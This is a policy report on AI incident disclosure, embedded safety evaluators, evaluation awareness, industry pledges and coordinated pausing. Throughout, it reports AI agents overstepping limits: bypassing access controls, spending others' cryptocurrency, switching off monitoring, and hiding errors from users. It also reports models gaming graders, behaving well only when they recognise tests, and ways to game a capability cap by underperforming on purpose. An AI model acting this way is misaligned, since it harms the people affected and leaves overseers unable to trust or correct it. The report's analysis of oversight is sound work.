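On 16 September, before the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI began publishing a list of cases in which its models had acted against instructions or without permission. It promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that may require the company to notify outsiders go on a "slow track" with no timetable, so OpenAI has the most freedom to delay reporting the incidents that matter most to other people.

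By mid-October the list had 19 cases, some almost comic and others more serious. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a user who asked for the names of large lakes with a citation from the browser. The agent found the right answer with a program, then uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite it. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a model got past a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

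These reports can help other developers know what to look for. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the answers the model got this way as correct. Forlini cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that earlier training rewarded agents for cheating that their graders missed. Another company could search its own training records for the same pattern.

But the list can't show how common such behaviour is. In one case, OpenAI says it found 27 summaries in which a model had given itself unauthorised instructions, but without knowing how many it checked, a reader can't tell whether this is rare. The company warns that the reports do not show frequency and that it has not published every case it knows about. Bonta's count of 80 incidents may use a different definition from the list's 19 cases, and outsiders can't match the two up.

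OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. In September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that its officials had known and kept quiet. OpenAI said this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The law did not clearly require OpenAI to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

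The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. OpenAI at least publishes a running list, which is partly why it looks worse.

### How staff raise concerns

When a company doesn't disclose an incident, its employees are often the only people who could reveal it. Companies naturally want employees to raise concerns internally first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any OpenAI employee can now flag a case of AI misbehaviour and ask for it to be published, but technical staff decide whether it is. OpenAI also has a general *Raising Concerns Policy*, under which it undertakes to acknowledge a concern within two business days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers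 at AI companies, welcomed the policy's separate category for AI safety concerns but could not tell whether the experts who review them would come from inside or outside the company. Under the same policy, leaking confidential information to the media is misconduct, as it is at most employers.

California's act protects employees who raise concerns with the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. A security engineer who thought in August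 that OpenAI should tell the Australian government sooner about the Medicare breach might not have been protected, since nobody expected the breach to kill 50 people. California's older whistleblower law might have helped if the engineer believed that the breach was illegal and reported it to the authorities. Europe's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

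The law is less help to people who have signed away their right to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not sign agreements never to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the terms.

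This is the clearest case in which speaking out worked, and it did so through the press. The following month, current and former staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let employees raise risks without retaliation. The letter influenced lawmakers. When California was considering SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor later vetoed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened an analysis with the letter. The governor then commissioned the expert report that prepared the way for SB 53.

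Internal channels have a weaker publicly known record, though their successes seldom become public. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo warning that the company's security was inadequate. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI denies that and says he leaked information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but his dismissal might well discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

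### The case against disclosure

One objection is that detailed reports help attackers. Epoch AI's Firefox test, in which a model turned security patches into attacks, has strengthened this concern. But a developer can usually tell the public that an agent broke into a system without explaining how. A full, private report from OpenAI in August would not have harmed Australia's government.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. If one developer publishes how it chose its training data, its rivals can copy the work without paying for the experiments. A developer that discloses alone puts itself at a disadvantage, much like one that is careful alone, which is a good reason for a law that applies to everyone. But some of what companies call trade secrets may not be. A company that trained on pirated books, for example, has a reason to hide its data that is unrelated to competition. Under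 SB 53, a developer may cut trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A more basic worry is that companies write these documents to reassure people. A developer chooses the tests, words the results and publishes them on the day it wants customers to buy the product. A long system card can leave readers thinking someone has checked everything in it. California's act bans false statements, but the ban helps only with clear falsehoods and excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The remedy is to have someone else examine the evidence. Some developers now allow embedded evaluators, though the developers can require some redactions.

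The objection to disclosure with the most recent evidence is that it makes companies less candid. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own account of agents that switched off its monitoring, as well as its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed, and they may advise staff to publish less and to write less down, including the objections that a safety adviser ought to put in writing. OpenAI complained that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

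Bonta answers this in the same complaint, which describes OpenAI's replies to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI did not extend its public openness to the official who had the power to act on what he learned. Still, companies have little reason to report incidents if the law punishes them as heavily for those they report as for those they hide.

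American aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and a pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI regulators could similarly reduce the penalty for an incident a developer reports promptly and keep the full penalty for one it conceals. The comparison is imperfect because the aviation system protects individual pilots, who have less to gain from hiding a pattern of failures than a company about to sell shares.

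Most of these objections are to full public disclosure, which tiered access avoids by giving each reader what they need. The victim would get the technical details at once, the regulator the full record in confidence, and the public a plain account of what happened and to whom. California and the EU already work partly this way. The drawback is that citizens have to trust the regulator to read what it receives and act on it. They cannot tell, for example, whether OpenAI reported the disabled monitoring to California as a critical safety incident, or whether it was required to. Recipients also need enough staff to respond. OpenAI's email about Medicare went to the agency that could fix the flaw, but went unopened for a day and a half.

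## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, reviewed the report with access to unpublished material. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, although the models may still have been as safe as Anthropic thought. It also found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response, an error that someone with only the public version would probably have missed.

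OpenAI has given outside researchers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and other abilities. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

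### What a check requires

In October 2026 Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluating a frontier model: expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). METR's tests of the software that companies use to monitor their own AI agents show why all four matter. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

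The testers needed expertise to think of ways an agent might hide. They also needed access, because the monitoring runs only inside the company. If OpenAI or Anthropic had paid them, they would have had a reason to test less thoroughly. If the companies could have blocked publication, the public might have heard only about the favorable results.

METR is funded by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a lot of free use of the companies' models. Its dependence on access is probably a bigger problem than the free use, because a company that dislikes one report can decline to invite METR back.

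### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. The six may not share their work with other METR researchers, even those working with Anthropic on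 other projects.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can make METR remove information that falls into narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators get less:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who has it |
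|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | Nobody named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. This lets Anthropic learn whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but it also gives an evaluator that wants more access a reason to soften its criticism.

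The evaluators have so far come in at the company's invitation. When thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, and said the agreements also supported its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord. ITPro describes the organisations' roles. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

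The fourth, Apollo Research, specialises in studying whether models secretly work against their developers. Six of its staff will spend four months assessing four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

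Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation, such as that a monitor was off for a weekend, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and an employee with embarrassing information may not want OpenAI involved.

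Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

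The narrow scope will let readers know exactly which claims Apollo examined. But if nobody thought to list OpenAI's worst problem, this arrangement is less likely than Anthropic's to uncover it.

### The fight over what evaluators can publish

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that as recently as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

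The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately characterise all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information from evaluators' reports, not to approve whole reports.

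Editing can matter even when it doesn't change a report's conclusions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed unpublished data, though the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same.

METR's record is partly reassuring and partly worrying for the companies. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to the most sensitive models by codename (METR, 2026). But it had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

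### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR has already checked one of Anthropic's most important public claims. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published two reports on 5 November. In one, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. In the other, it judged that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

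METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, which outsiders could not have measured. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. Staff using the newest internal model said in Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

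METR's estimate and the August claim measure different things. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, its speed without that extra help would have been 1.2. AI would then have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than twice. With a speed of 3, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.1. Anthropic's narrow claim may therefore have been right, even if the report as a whole led readers to underestimate the acceleration.

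METR also acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress within a year, but it was not confident in this because its understanding changed several times during the work.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic remove anything, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive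 and could show others how to go faster. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show how the narrower redaction rules announced in October will work.

Earlier reviews lost less to redaction. METR (2025) judged the redactions in one of Anthropic's reports justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

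McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is also more useful to competitors, so the public will tend to see the least of it when the danger is greatest. A government could read the full version without publishing it, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for this purpose.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. Big banks and AI developers both know more about their own risks than any outsider does. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

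The biggest difference is that a regulator appoints bank examiners, and the bank can neither choose nor refuse them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. Regulators can also order a bank to fix what examiners find, but METR can only publish its criticism.

Evaluators inside AI companies may be better than bank examiners at making their findings public. Bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential, partly because publishing them could start a bank run. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, and most of its depositors knew nothing about them. The examiners had access to the bank and legal power over it, but didn't get the problems fixed in time.

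Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison also fails because there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while METR's six could spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

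Krell is right if the evaluators are supposed to show that nothing is wrong. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks and the team reads the records of 10,000 tasks chosen at random, it has about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. A million records would almost certainly include several cases, but the team would need software to screen them and would have to make sure that the software recognised those cases. Finding some faults takes far fewer people. One METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. A report of faults from a team this small is therefore much more informative than a report that it found none.

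### Who should choose the auditor

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that also asks for protection against retaliation. These proposals would improve the terms of evaluation, but companies could still pick evaluators they expected to be lenient.

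A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. METR already avoids the payment problem, but AI companies still choose their evaluators. Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Rechecking would be harder too, because a second team can't verify a model's alignment as easily as a smoke reading.

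Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, have since worked on ways to organise outside checks. Brundage founded AVERI, which promotes auditing of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit that relies partly on the company's own statements to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from one. Companies would look for the easiest regulator, so the government would have to check the regulators' results and withdraw licences from lax ones. Either plan would probably need a law to make auditing compulsory for reluctant developers.

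### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem even for a well-chosen auditor with full access. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will pass the test and misbehave in use. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this awareness weakens assessments of alignment.

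An evaluator might run 200 tests on a model that recognises 90% of them as tests. If the model never breaks the rules in a test it recognises, but does so 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real, only the 20 unrecognised tests can reveal a violation. The evaluator should expect to see one, and has a 36% chance of seeing none. One violation in 200 tests is a rate of 0.5%, while the rate in use would be 5%.

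In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that a model can behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the share of tests in which it did so fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and it acted covertly more often when the researchers altered its written reasoning so that it no longer thought it was in a test. The training probably reduced covert behaviour, but by less than the test results suggested.

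Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or look inside the network for signs that the model has recognised a test and suppress them. When Anthropic did the latter with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Embedded evaluators can also study records of the model's ordinary work for the company. Checking Apollo's claim about internal use requires this kind of evidence.

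Those records are useful only if they are complete. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as carefully as any critical security system. OpenAI's agents have already switched off some of the company's monitoring, so an evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in the records also has to check for gaps.

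## Safety agreements between competing developers

METR can examine Anthropic, and Apollo Research can examine OpenAI, but neither can hold one company to what another has promised. Companies that want their competitors bound by the same promises have to reach an agreement with them. So far, competitors have agreed to exchange some information and have signed general pledges. Some people at the companies now want them to pause development together or cap how capable models may become, but competition law may forbid this.

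### What competitors share and promise

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, its aims included advancing safety research, working out best practices, and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and others. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from people misusing them, and worrying new abilities.

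Companies have good reasons to share this kind of information. The strings of text that Andy Zou's team used to get past chatbots' safety training in 2023 worked on several companies' products, so a company that warned the others could protect them while giving up little itself. But the exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI told the other members about the Medicare breach before it told Australia.

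Public pledges also began in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July and eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks. Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and that the announcement had no enforcement terms.

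At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), made a more demanding commitment. They promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks. But each company set its own thresholds and could change them, and no one was responsible for comparing them.

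### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord, which is 308 words long by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, describes four layers of control that each company should have. The last column of this table applies these layers to OpenAI's Medicare breach, three months before the signing.

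| Layer | What the company should do | What it might have done about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use, and keep them from hacking | Stop the agent, or raise an alarm that day |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and have faults fixed | Notice that the monitoring had missed the agent |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Find the same gap if the company's own team did not |
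| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that staff fix the problems | Order repairs and ask why Australia had not been told |

Even if every layer had worked, Australia might not have been told anything. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and the accord doesn't require either of them to publish the findings or warn a victim. It also sets no deadline for hiring the auditor and no penalty for failing to hire one.

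The accord also contains nothing on slowing the pace of development, which the companies had spent September discussing. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, points out this omission in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American laboratory had now committed to several layers of audits and reviews, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord may change little for some companies. AI Central argues that every frontier laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight.

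A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States examined the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Its lawyers would strike phrases such as "we believe each company should", because no one can prove that a company has broken a belief. The official found "will" only in the companies' commitment to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is therefore the accord's firmest promise.

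### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to give it some legal force. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, which can include breaking a public promise, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted of the 2023 commitments. The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choices.

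A company that never hired an auditor could reply that it had only said what companies *should* do, but the accord's closing lines, quoted by IANS, are more definite. The signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" and that the four steps will give customers confidence in the technology. The FTC could use the first statement to argue that the companies made a promise and the second to argue that customers were meant to rely on it. But without a deadline, a company could say it was still looking for an auditor. The FTC would have a much easier case against a company that falsely claimed to have one.

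The penalty might come late, too. For a first deception, the FTC usually gets an order against the company and can collect large fines only if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

The FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The administration's 2025 AI plan directed the FTC not to burden innovation unduly, but Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency still pursues false claims about AI products. In Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, says the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has made it plain that Trump alone decides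 what the agency does. If so, Trump, who praised the accord for its "self-policing", would decide whether the FTC enforces it.

### Pausing together

Nothing in the accord commits a company to stop if its rival finds a danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such an arrangement in 2023, when both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

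1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer, perhaps with an auditor's help, isolates the model, studies why it failed, and adds safeguards.
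5. Work resumes only when the models meet an agreed safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. If the three companies had signed up to the scheme, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on similar models as well. They might then have disagreed with OpenAI about whether Anthropic's Mythos was "similar" to Astra. Alaga and Schuett list possible criteria for similarity, such as size, training data and computing power, but leave the definition to later research.

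The scheme also assumes that a developer can withdraw a model it has released, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models. This condition would exclude several Chinese developers unless they stopped publishing theirs.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
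| Voluntary pausing | No one, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, under a contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what happens now, and it is the version Alaga and Schuett like least. Under a pausing agreement, a company could decide to pay the penalty and carry on. A $1 billion penalty would be less than six days of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate reported in August 2026. Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor is close to the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, although companies may not trust one organisation with so much power over their business. If each company had its own auditor, a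 company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, since the pause would give it time to catch up. Legal requirements would bind every company, but they would need legislation.

False alarms would also be more disruptive than they are now. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a danger. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Each false alarm would stop the whole industry instead of one company. Auditors could repeat a failed test before telling anyone else, but this would give a real danger more time to spread.

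### A common limit on capability

The limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's essay of 30 November would set in advance how far AI may exceed human ability, whereas a pause starts when a test finds a danger. Companies would raise the limits over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards each time it wanted to pass one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put it forward on 22 November.

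To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a passage one word at a time and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Models work with tokens, which may be parts of words, but the calculation is the same.) If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose a passage has four words, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 4, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might have given probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a perplexity of the fourth root of 32, or about 2.4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. If the minimum were 3, the developer could not train the second model until the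 developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number that a developer can calculate during training with little computation. People can also take a version of the test, which helps if the limit is set relative to human ability. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts to estimate how predictable the language is.

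Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model that has learned from rewards to write and test software for a whole day may predict ordinary text no better than it did before that training.

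Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Unlike most tests, a cap would give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are. A developer could add a step that halves the probability of every word and gives the remainder to nonsense. This would double the perplexity of the better model from 2.4 to 4.8 and bring it within the limit. The developer could then remove the step whenever it wanted the model's full ability.

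Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on perplexity mainly limits pretraining, so companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. If Yoshua Bengio is right, graders sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating during that stage. A badly chosen limit could therefore push companies towards the kind of training that makes models harder to control.

An auditor with access to the model could catch the simplest tricks, and the developers could combine perplexity with tests of practical skill. But Kaplan and Pachocki work for competitors, and any measure will suit one company better than another, so each company has a reason to prefer one that puts its own models furthest from the limit.

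### When restraint is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

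Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask judges to make an exception for their profession.

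Felstead's main point is that the features that make a pause work also prove there is an agreement. Suppose several developers sign a contract that requires them to stop when any of them finds a dangerous ability, notify one another, let someone verify that they have stopped, and pay a penalty if they restart early. Each clause gives the companies more reason to trust one another, but would also help a plaintiff show that they had agreed to restrict output, what the terms were, and how they enforced them. A purely voluntary pause creates little legal risk because there is no agreement, but it gives rivals little assurance for the same reason. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a mutual auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still cut another company's output.

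Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient towards AI, whose dangers fall mostly on people who buy nothing from these companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of losing, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a pause had cost 50 million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $1.5 billion.

On 18 September 2026, before there was any formal pause, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought a lawsuit of this kind on behalf of subscribers across the country. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, which the suit calls SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs date the alleged agreement mostly to 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for slower development and Altman,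 Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite the statement that employees of several developers signed in July.

The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own. They accuse the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", which is close to the accord's position that each company is responsible for its own technology. Their case is weakest on evidence of an agreement. Saying "I agree" to an essay is not obviously a commitment to do anything, and the companies did not act as if they had made one, since Anthropic released a new model two days into OpenAI's September pause.

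### Exemptions, guidance and the fear of collusion

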